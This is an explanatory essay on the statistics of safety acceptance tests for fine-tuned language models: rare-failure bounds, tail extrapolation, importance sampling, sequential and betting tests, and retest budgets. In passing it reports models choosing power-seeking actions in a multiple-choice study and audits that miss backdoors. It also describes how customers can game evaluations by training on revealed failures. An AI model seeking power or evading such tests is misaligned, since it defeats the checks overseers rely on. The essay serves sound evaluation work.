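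If failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modeling varying probabilities, Broadwater and Broadwater's five-answer results imply that ρ is about 0.6 for Qwen and 0.5 for Gemma. The same calculation predicts that 26% of prompts for Qwen and about 4% for Gemma should produce at least one failure in 150 attempts, close to the actual figures of 27% and 5%.

If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, a provider that sends 93 prompts five times each collects 465 answers, but they give only as much information as about 137 independent ones. Sending each prompt 150 times would raise this to just 154. The grader's mistakes can also cluster, because if it misgrades the model's usual answer to one prompt, five copies of that answer may produce five false alarms.

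Repeated answers can still be worthwhile if prompts are expensive. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is

k = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

where C is the cost of a new prompt and c is the cost of generating and grading one answer. If a clinician's test case costs 50 times as much as an answer, and ρ is 0.6, the provider should collect about six answers to each case. If the clinician also has to grade every answer, c is much higher and the best number falls toward one. When prompts come from a large log of customer traffic, each costs almost nothing, and the provider should send every prompt once.

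## Rare failures and the number of tests they require

Some failures are so serious that a provider would want them to occur less than once in 10,000 answers, or even once in a million. A model that meets this standard will usually complete an acceptance test with no failures, but so will many models that are much worse.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails with probability p on each independently drawn prompt, it gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To hold the consumer's risk at β for a model with failure rate p, the provider needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ β. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

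n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for a 10% consumer's risk | For 5% | For 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Cutting the consumer's risk from 10% to 1% only doubles the number of tests, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The 5% column corresponds to 95% confidence, for which the rule of three is a shortcut. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p. This also means that n clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Qi and colleagues' set of harmful instructions has 330 prompts. If a model refused them all, the provider could conclude only that it fails on fewer than about 0.9% of such requests. That conclusion assumes the 330 prompts are a random sample of the requests users might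 make, which hand-written prompts are not.

Users will send a model far more requests than an acceptance test includes. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 97% chance of passing a 299-prompt test. If users then send it a million similar requests, it will fail about 100 times.

A longer test that allows no failures catches more bad models but also rejects many good ones. Williams and colleagues found extremist answers in 0.005% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. If a provider set its limit at 0.01% and required 29,956 tests without a failure, a model with half the permitted failure rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. To accept that model 95% of the time and still reject 90% of models at the limit, the provider would need about 248,000 prompts and would have to allow up to 18 failures. On that many prompts, a grader with a 1% false positive rate would add about 2,500 false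 alarms.

### The case against testing for ultra-low rates

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before language models. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period without failures can justify. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of getting through another t hours at

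t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more without one. Engineers would have to test it for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more. By the same rule, a model that passes 29,956 tests without a failure has about a 3% chance of handling its next million requests without one.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion by counting inputs. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second processes 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of a failure during the flight below 10⁻⁹, the program must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Testers running one copy of such a program would wait more than a million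 years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but are quick to test. If an input arrived once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. Language models are closer to this exception than aircraft are, because a provider can run thousands of tests at once. About three million answers without a failure would rule out a failure rate above one in a million. If each answer cost a tenth of a cent to generate and grade, this would cost $3,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would cost $3 million, and the provider would struggle to find three billion realistic prompts for a booking assistant.

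Littlewood and Strigini argue that better statistics would not solve the problem, which is a lack of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protective systems, which for a language model might include a filter on its answers.

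### Evidence from similar models

A provider has some evidence about a new model before testing it, because it has already tested the base model and perhaps thousands of fine-tuned versions. Littlewood and Strigini's method can include this evidence, which in the simplest case counts as b extra clean tests. If b is 20,000, the provider needs only about 10,000 new clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.01%.

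Very strong conclusions still require very strong prior evidence. In one example, engineers want to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe that conclusion before they start testing.

A long record of success could justify such a belief. If all n earlier products built with the same method met the standard, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 92% after ten successes and 99.9% after a thousand. Few software companies in 1993 had built a thousand similar products, but a large fine-tuning service could have that many models. But the provider usually knows only that its earlier models passed a test and caused no reported harm, not whether they met the standard.

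The calculation also assumes that the next model is like the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products, and the same problem applies to fine-tuned models. In Seth and colleagues' experiments, training on code barely affected one model's refusals and removed most of another's. A customer who is trying to remove safeguards is even less likely to produce a model that resembles the others.

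Much depends on this assumption. Suppose the provider is 99% sure that a new model belongs to a family that fails once in a million requests, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in a thousand. It should then expect about 11 failures per million requests, ten of them because of the 1% chance that the model is the worse kind. After 2,995 clean tests, that chance falls to 0.05% and the expected number of failures to about 1.5 per million. The tests alone could not have justified such a low figure. If the provider had been only 90% sure at first, it should still expect about 6.5 failures per million after the same tests.

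### Getting more from each test

A provider can also choose its tests more cleverly than by random sampling, but it first has to decide whether it wants to find failures or estimate how often they happen. If a red team, a group that attacks a model to expose its weaknesses, finds a prompt that produces instructions for a weapon, the provider knows that the failure is possible but not how often, if ever, users will cause it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searching for bad prompts can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. To estimate a rate, the provider has to know how likely the tested prompts and answers are in normal use.

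#### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each answer failed. Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability that a prompt produces a failure, f(x) in the notation used earlier. Even when every answer in a test is safe, some prompts have a higher f(x) than others, and the highest values can help predict what will happen with many more prompts. The method has four steps:

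1. Draw a sample of prompts and measure f(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln f(x)), which increases with f(x).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N to forecast the highest failure probability among N prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The upper tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, this relationship is a straight line.

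Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically fails 0.1% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. On the line through these two points, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 fails about 4.6% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. A provider could therefore expect a prompt that fails regularly to appear after launch, even if it had never seen one before.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all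 the measured probabilities. In an acceptance test, a low forecast is the more dangerous error because it can lead the provider to serve a bad model.

They also ran a test closer to customer use, generating 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. For a multiple-choice question, they forecast the highest probability, across all these prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action such as seeking power. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

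Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A real failure can take many forms, so a provider would usually have to sample answers and grade them. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. In 75% of cases, their method correctly predicted whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%.

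Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different sample can change the forecast considerably. The experiments extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the sample. Both sets of prompts also came from the same population, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when users change their behavior or attackers adapt. A failure that occurs only with a trigger missing from the sample would not affect the line at all.

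#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester samples from a distribution Q that produces more failures than the usual distribution P. To correct for this, each failure x has weight P(x)/Q(x), and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version does so half the time. A tester who samples 500 answers from each would probably see no harmful ones from the original and about 250 from the altered version. The tester weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and these weights average 1/5,000. Adding the weights and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

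Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the idea to prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For three tiny language models, they estimated how often a random input would make a particular token (a word or piece of a word) the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To measure them, they ran each model on about four billion inputs for each of eight kinds of text, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

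Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Another method, which extrapolated from patterns in the model's internal activity, did less well but still beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in it because it doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure, and importance sampling fails when nobody can find one. They imagine a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would be practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that output would be easy.

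*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later found, in the same setting, that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The paper's alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might take nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the output and makes varied copies of them. The estimate is the product of the steps' probabilities.

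Their method was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate. Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs, so neither shows that these methods would work on a customer's assistant.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, came much closer to an acceptance test by applying importance sampling to a model's answers. They first showed how much a single answer can miss. Five models with safety training answered 313 harmful requests, once with the most likely word chosen at every step and then 10,000 times with random sampling:

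| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, researchers altered each model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted them to correct for the change. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

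Because this method needs less computation, they could also measure the effect of wording. Another model rephrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated probability of about one in eight million, but its worst rewording had a probability of 28%. A provider that measured a single wording very precisely could therefore still be badly wrong about the risk from users who ask the same thing differently.

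The smallest estimates deserve less trust. Angell and colleagues compared their results with 10,000 ordinary samples, which cannot confirm a probability of one in eight million. They also left out of the comparison any requests for which ordinary sampling had found no failures.

The method requires access to the weights, which a provider has. It also depends on an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. A version that refuses less would help measure how often a model helps with fraud, but it might never produce the unfair loan decisions that a lending assistant makes. The provider might then get an estimate near zero for a common failure. The provider would also need to check that the alteration still worked after each customer's fine-tuning. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

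#### Concentrating samples on suspicious prompts

A simpler approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, which requires no access to its weights. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. Lowering the temperature reduced the failure rate slightly, from 7.6% at 1.0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and about 5.5% at 0.

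A longer paper on the same method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, reports that models with similar scores in a short test can have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. The short test could easily miss real differences between models because it used only three answers to each of about 90 prompts. Even 270 independent answers without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 1.1%, and the limit would be closer to 3.3% if the three answers to each prompt were nearly identical.

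Sampling every prompt many times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts were worth sampling more. They began with the prompts that had produced no failures in the five-answer run described earlier. For a single prompt, five answers without a failure rule out only a failure probability above 45%. In the 150-answer run, 790 of the 4,923 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B produced at least one failure, as did 214 of the 5,610 for Gemma 3n E4B.

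They trained a small statistical model on the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the five-answer test. It then ranked the apparently safe prompts by risk, without using the results of the longer run. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, about 74,000 answers were enough to find 201 failing prompts, compared with about 79 for a random choice. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed was simpler and worked almost as well.

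A provider could use such a ranking to find weaknesses in a customer's model, but a low score is not evidence that a prompt is safe, since about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top 10%. The rankings also came from one benchmark and were fitted separately to each model. A provider would need to check that they worked on a customer's traffic, or that a ranking learned from the base model still worked after fine-tuning.

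The failure rate among the top-ranked prompts also cannot be used as the overall rate. Among Qwen's apparently safe prompts, 40.8% of the highest-ranked tenth produced a hidden failure, compared with 16.0% of the full set. To estimate the overall rate, the provider should also test a random sample of the other nine tenths and weight each group's rate by its share of the prompts. Here, about 13.3% of the remaining prompts had hidden failures, so the estimate would be 0.1 × 40.8% + 0.9 × 13.3%, or about 16%.

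## Stopping a test early and testing again

A provider watching the results of an acceptance test come in may want to stop once the answer looks clear. A customer whose model fails may want to change something and try again. Stopping early and retesting are both reasonable, but they raise the chance of serving a bad model if the provider uses a plan designed for a single test of fixed size.

### Why repeated checks inflate the error

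The earlier plans for failure rates of 0.5% and 2% ranged from 114 prompts with no failures allowed to 462 prompts with five. Under any one of these plans, a model with a 2% failure rate has at most a 10% chance of being served. That chance rises to 23% if the provider instead checks the results after 114, 194, 265, 333, 398 and 462 prompts and accepts the model the first time it meets the limit for that number of prompts, because the model then has to pass only one of the six checks.

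More checks make the problem worse. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes "sampling to a foregone conclusion", in which a researcher keeps collecting data and testing it against the same threshold until the test rejects a true hypothesis, which it eventually will. Similarly, a provider that kept testing this way would eventually accept every model with a failure rate of exactly 2%.

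*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) measured the effect in simulations of a similar decision. A registry of skills, which are instruction files for AI agents, had to decide whether each skill improved an agent's results. When the registry repeated, after every new result, a standard test with a nominal error rate of 5%, it admitted between 20% and 34.5% of useless skills.

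Stopping a test early changes neither risk if no possible set of remaining results could change the decision. Chen and Li (2026) apply this rule to audits of model updates in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. In their experiments, it skipped up to 71% of the planned queries for updates that had made a model worse. Under the plan with 465 prompts and up to five failures, the provider could refuse a model at its sixth failure, so a model with a 2% failure rate would need about 292 prompts on average. The rule would save almost no prompts for good models, because even one with no failures would have to answer 460 prompts before its acceptance was certain.

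### Wald's sequential test

During World War II, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a decision after every result. It compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. With k failures in n tests, the results are

R = (0.02 / 0.005)ᵏ × (0.98 / 0.995)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

times as likely at a failure rate of 2% as at 0.5%. Each failure multiplies R by 4 and each pass multiplies it by about 0.985. The provider refuses the model when R rises to an upper limit A, accepts it when R falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise sends another prompt.

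The limits follow from the two risks. Let α be the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk. Every sequence of results that ends in refusal is at least A times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%. The same must therefore hold for the total probability of refusal, which is 1 − β at 2% and α at 0.5%. So A can be at most (1 − β)/α, and the same reasoning shows that B must be at least β/(1 − α). Wald used these values as the limits. For risks of 5% and 10%, they are

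A = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

B = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

Solving for n gives a simple set of rules:

| Failures so far | Accept once the test reaches | Refuse if the latest failure came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 prompts | – |
| 1 | 241 | – |
| 2 | 333 | – |
| 3 | 425 | the first 86 prompts |
| 4 | 518 | the first 178 |
| 5 | 610 | the first 271 |

To find the average length of the test, it helps to work with the logarithm of R. A failure adds 1.386 and a pass subtracts 0.0152, so for a model with a 0.5% failure rate the average change per prompt is

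0.005 × 1.386 − 0.995 × 0.0152 ≈ −0.0082

The test ends near ln B = −2.251 with probability 95% and near ln A = 2.890 with probability 5%, so the average ending value is −1.994. Dividing this by the average change per prompt gives about 244 prompts. The same calculation for a model with a 2% failure rate gives about 185.

These averages are somewhat too low because they assume the test stops exactly at a limit. One failure moves the logarithm so far that it usually jumps past the upper limit. Tracking the possible results prompt by prompt gives averages of about 255 and 220, with a producer's risk of 3.1% and a consumer's risk of 10.1%. The fixed plan has almost the same risks but needs 465 prompts, so Wald's test needs about half as many on average.

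The savings are smaller for models between the two rates, which need more than 300 prompts on average. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, likewise notes that comparing two closely matched language models may take almost the whole benchmark. About 9% of models at either 0.5% or 2% would still be undecided after 465 prompts. The provider could set a maximum of 1,000 prompts in advance and refuse any model still undecided by then. This would raise the producer's risk by about 0.3 percentage points and could not raise the consumer's risk.

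Early stopping matters most when answers are expensive to grade, as when a clinician must do it. If a machine grades the answers, a provider can run all 465 prompts at once and may save little time by stopping early. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) warns that stopping points can vary between runs, making results harder to reproduce. A customer who disputes a refusal after 60 prompts will want to know why another model was tested on 400, so the provider should record the prompt order and random seeds.

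### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

Wald's limits control the two risks only approximately. A newer family of tests gives exact guarantees and lets the provider stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the evidence in these tests as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

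Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model's failure rate is at least 2%. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, a gain of about 1.5%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, a loss of three quarters. If the failure rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

0.98 × (0.995 / 0.98) + 0.02 × (0.005 / 0.02) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

On average, the bettor then breaks even, or loses money if the failure rate is higher. Statisticians call the running total an e-process if the bettor's expected money never exceeds the starting $1 when the hypothesis is true, however the bettor decides when to stop.

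By Ville's inequality, such a bettor has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. If the chance were higher, the bettor could stop at $10 and end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in this game. The provider can therefore check after every answer and serve the model if the money reaches $10, while keeping the consumer's risk at or below 10%. A model with no failures reaches $10 after 152 prompts, and it takes about 91 passes to make up for each failure.

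A separate bet against the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.5% can control the producer's risk. Each failure multiplies the money by 4, and the provider refuses the model when the money reaches $20. Three failures within the first 79 prompts are enough for a refusal. Wald's limits of 149 and 86 are slightly more lenient because they don't guarantee each risk separately.

The bettor may also change the size of the bets as results come in, so the provider doesn't have to guess the model's true failure rate in advance. This flexibility can make tests of bad candidates longer. Chettupalli and Dingari compared a betting test with a fixed-size test, each with an 80% chance of admitting a helpful skill. The fixed-size test used 137 results. The betting test needed an average of 148 for a helpful skill and 227 for a useless one.

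#### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statisticians deny that stopping rules matter. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that conclusions based only on a prior and the observed data are valid regardless of why testing ended. Suppose a provider starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and accepts a model once the probability that its rate is at least 2% drops to 10%. If the failure rates of the models it receives follow that prior, at least 90% of the models it accepts will have rates below 2%.

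However, a model whose rate is exactly 2% would pass about 24% of the time within 461 prompts, almost the same as with the six checks above. The Bayesian rule limits the share of bad models among those accepted, but it doesn't limit the chance that a particular bad model passes. A limit on that chance is safer for fine-tuning services, because customers choose what to submit and can make any prior wrong.

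### Richter and colleagues' test for a change in behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied the betting method to fine-tuned models in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. Their test gives the same prompt to a base model and a changed model, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 on a trait such as toxicity. The bettor bets that the two models' scores follow different distributions.

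If the base model's answer scores b and the changed model's scores b′, the bettor's money is multiplied by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts to tell the models' scores apart. Its output stays between −½ and ½. The tolerance ε is the largest change the tester is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest difference between the models' average values of φ that any network of this kind could find. If that difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε, so the bettor cannot expect a profit. At a 5% significance level, the test reports a change when the bettor's money reaches 20 times its starting value.

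#### What the experiments found

The researchers tried the strictest version of the test, with ε = 0, on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They used LoRA to train each model on up to 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten corrupted checkpoints along the way. They compared the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers with the original model's, repeating the test 48 times with up to 2,000 prompts. The test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it took fewer prompts to detect those that had changed more.

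To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds. The false positive rate stayed below 5% in 24 repetitions of up to 4,000 prompts. They also compared the betting test with repeated use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions. The standard test gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test's rates were 4.2%, 0% and 0%. But each model had only 24 runs, so the difference is between two false alarms and one or none. Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations are much stronger evidence that repeated checks cause errors.

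Another experiment used larger tolerances and five versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different mix of harmless, ordinary tasks. All five became more toxic on average. One, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, became more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. When the tolerance was 0.0038, which is the distance between Llama 3's answers under two sets of sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. The test detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's true distance from the original.

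The method also works for testing abilities. The researchers set the tolerance to how much Llama 3's translation scores changed when they added examples to its prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23 8B, a better translator, in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts.

#### Why it is not an acceptance test

Richter and colleagues' test assumes that the model has not changed much unless there is strong evidence otherwise. If a provider served every model for which the test raised no alarm, it would control the risk of refusing unchanged models but not the risk of serving bad ones. The least changed checkpoints in the experiment would have passed about a fifth of the time after 2,000 prompts, although they were trained on unsafe answers. With fewer prompts, bad models would pass even more often.

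The test is also a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose each answer scores 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and fine-tuning raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%. With no tolerance, even a bettor who knew both rates would need about 620 prompts on average to detect the change, and both models would have to answer each one. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the bettor would need about 2,800. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bettor would lose money on average and might never detect the change, even though the distance between the models can be almost 0.015. Richter and colleagues' guarantee of eventual detection assumes that the bettor's money grows fast enough, which is impossible here.

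A harmless change in most answers can raise an alarm. A customer who trains a model to write crime fiction may shift all its toxicity scores slightly without causing a single policy violation. Richter and colleagues suggest using the test for screening before a fuller evaluation, which suits it better. They also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. An alarm would be a reason to test a model more, but the provider should not cut back on testing because the model did not raise one.

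### Putting the burden of proof on the model

The $10 bet described earlier starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the model is unacceptable, so a lack of evidence keeps the model out of service. Several papers use this approach for related decisions. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), the hypothesis to disprove is that an event happens at least as often as a stated limit. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks an organization that wants to change an AI agent to show that the agent's rate of harm is below a declared ceiling. If the existing logs cannot settle this, the method identifies what further evidence is needed.

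Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, apply the same burden of proof to side effects. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect. The developer then has to show that the updated model's decisions differ from the old model's on at most, say, 5% of other inputs. The test needs no human labels because it only compares the two models, and the developer can stop testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

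Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by ordinary LoRA updates fell inside the declared area. When the researchers also trained models to copy the old model's decisions on other prompts, many could meet the 5% limit after a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, but these prompts were mainly multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, no update met the limit, and processing the unchanged model's requests in different batches was enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of its answers. The method could therefore suit a loan classifier better than a chatbot. A provider would still have to test for failures, because some changes may be improvements and some of the decisions that stay the same may be harmful.

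Early acceptance is harder to justify when the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) studied auditors who search for groups of inputs on which a model performs badly. Their method uses two opposing hypotheses, that no such group exists and that the auditor's search will find one. The auditor can fail the model as soon as there is enough evidence against the first hypothesis, sometimes after only about 20 observations.

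To pass the model, the auditor must disprove the second hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid statistical test can do this with useful probability before the auditor has run all the tests set aside for the search, because the next prompt might expose the weakness. Wald's test, by contrast, can accept a model early because every prompt is a random draw from the same population, so early results are representative of later ones.

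A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations where a model had a weakness in chemistry, auditors with fixed search strategies often passed it because they rarely searched where the weakness was. A provider could measure the failure rate with random prompts and also run a targeted search, using the search results to reject a model but not to pass it.

### When a refused model comes back

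Even a valid test loses its protection if a customer can take it repeatedly. With a consumer's risk of 10% per attempt and independent tests, an unacceptable model passes at least once in five attempts with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts is 88%. Repeated attempts help worse models less. A model with a 3% failure rate has a 0.5% chance of passing the 465-prompt plan on a single attempt, and about a 10% chance of passing it at least once in 20.

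Chettupalli and Dingari found the same problem in their simulated registry. A useless skill passed a valid betting test 12.7% of the time within five attempts and 42.4% of the time within 20. When the registry used a confidence interval that it rechecked during each test, a useless skill passed 98.1% of the time within 20 attempts.

Forbidding second attempts would be unfair to honest customers, because even a good test rejects some acceptable models, and customers can often fix those it rejects correctly. A retry should not count against a customer if the provider's test was broken, as it may have been in the case described in the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*.

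#### Pooling the evidence

If a customer resubmits the same weights, the provider should continue the old test instead of starting a new one. In the betting test, the model's balance carries over, so the 10% limit covers all the attempts together. The provider can easily check whether the weights are identical.

Pooling is less fair when the customer has retrained the model. Suppose a model fails on 9 of 465 prompts, and the customer then reduces its failure rate to 0.5%. The repaired model would need about 960 more prompts on average to reach $10 if the old losses carried over, but about 280 if the test started over. But if retraining always restarted the test, a customer could retrain with a new random seed just to erase a bad result. Pooling therefore works for identical weights, but a provider needs another safeguard when the weights have changed.

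#### Giving each customer an error budget

The provider can instead divide the permitted consumer's risk among a customer's attempts. For example, it could allow 5% on the first attempt and halve the allowance each time, so that the total never exceeds 10%. With the betting test, this means doubling the money a model must reach:

| Attempt | Consumer's risk allowed | Money needed | Prompts if none fail | Average prompts for a model at 0.5% |
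|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $20 | 198 | 366 |
| 2 | 2.5% | $40 | 243 | 451 |
| 3 | 1.25% | $80 | 289 | 536 |
| 4 | 0.63% | $160 | 335 | 620 |
| 5 | 0.31% | $320 | 380 | 705 |

The averages don't account for any rule that refuses models early. Each new attempt requires only about 85 more prompts on average for an acceptable model. When Chettupalli and Dingari divided the error budget over repeated submissions of a skill, the chance of admitting a useless one within 20 attempts fell from 42.4% to 2.4%. For a typical helpful skill, the tenth attempt needed about 61 more tests than the first.

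The provider has to decide which jobs share a budget. If each project has its own budget, a customer can get a new budget by renaming the project. A single budget for each customer prevents this but makes testing harder for a company with many models. Even so, dividing a 10% risk equally among 300 jobs would lengthen the average test for an acceptable model only from about 280 prompts to about 980.

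Neither kind of budget stops a customer from opening new accounts. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest identity checks or a deposit that a dishonest customer could lose. A provider could also compare training files across accounts to find resubmissions.

#### Using new prompts

A budget is valid only if the customer has not fitted the model to the test. If the provider reuses the 465 prompts, a customer who learns which ones failed can add refusals for those prompts to the training data. The model might then pass while its failure rate on other prompts stays at 2%.

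Drawing new prompts after the customer submits the training file prevents this. Chettupalli and Dingari tested the idea with a skill that contained the answers to 300 public examples. The registry generated the test questions only after the skill was submitted. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 12 of 191 correctly both with and without the skill.

New prompts require more computation under a relative standard, because the base model has to answer them too. Chen and Li reduce this computation by reusing the older model's stored answers, so only the updated model has to run. Their guarantee requires the training data and settings to be fixed independently of the test prompts, and they give an example where the guarantee fails because the update was chosen using those prompts. A customer who has seen detailed results from an earlier attempt may break the same condition.

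Stored answers can also become outdated. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, every testing rule admitted 65% to 99% of useless skills when the comparison used results collected before the underlying model improved. The risk is lower for a base model with frozen weights, but the provider should still collect the base model's answers again if the system prompt, sampling settings or serving software changes.

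Some tests, such as cases written by clinicians, are too expensive to replace for each attempt. Chettupalli and Dingari point to two older methods for protecting a fixed test set, the reusable holdout and the Ladder leaderboard, which add noise to the reported results or make them less precise. A provider could also build a large bank of cases, draw some at random for each attempt, and retire any that it shows to a customer.

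### How much to tell the customer

OpenAI's list of failed categories may not be enough for a customer to find the cause. For example, if a booking assistant fails for "illicit" content, its developer may not know which requests it answered or what to change in a training file of ordinary support messages. The failed prompts and answers would be far more useful.

They would also help a customer who wants to pass without fixing the model. Even exact failure counts help, because the customer can make small changes and keep whichever version scores best on the same prompts. Using new prompts for the retest removes much of this advantage. If the customer trains on the failures it has seen and the model then passes on new prompts, the repair has probably worked for that kind of prompt.

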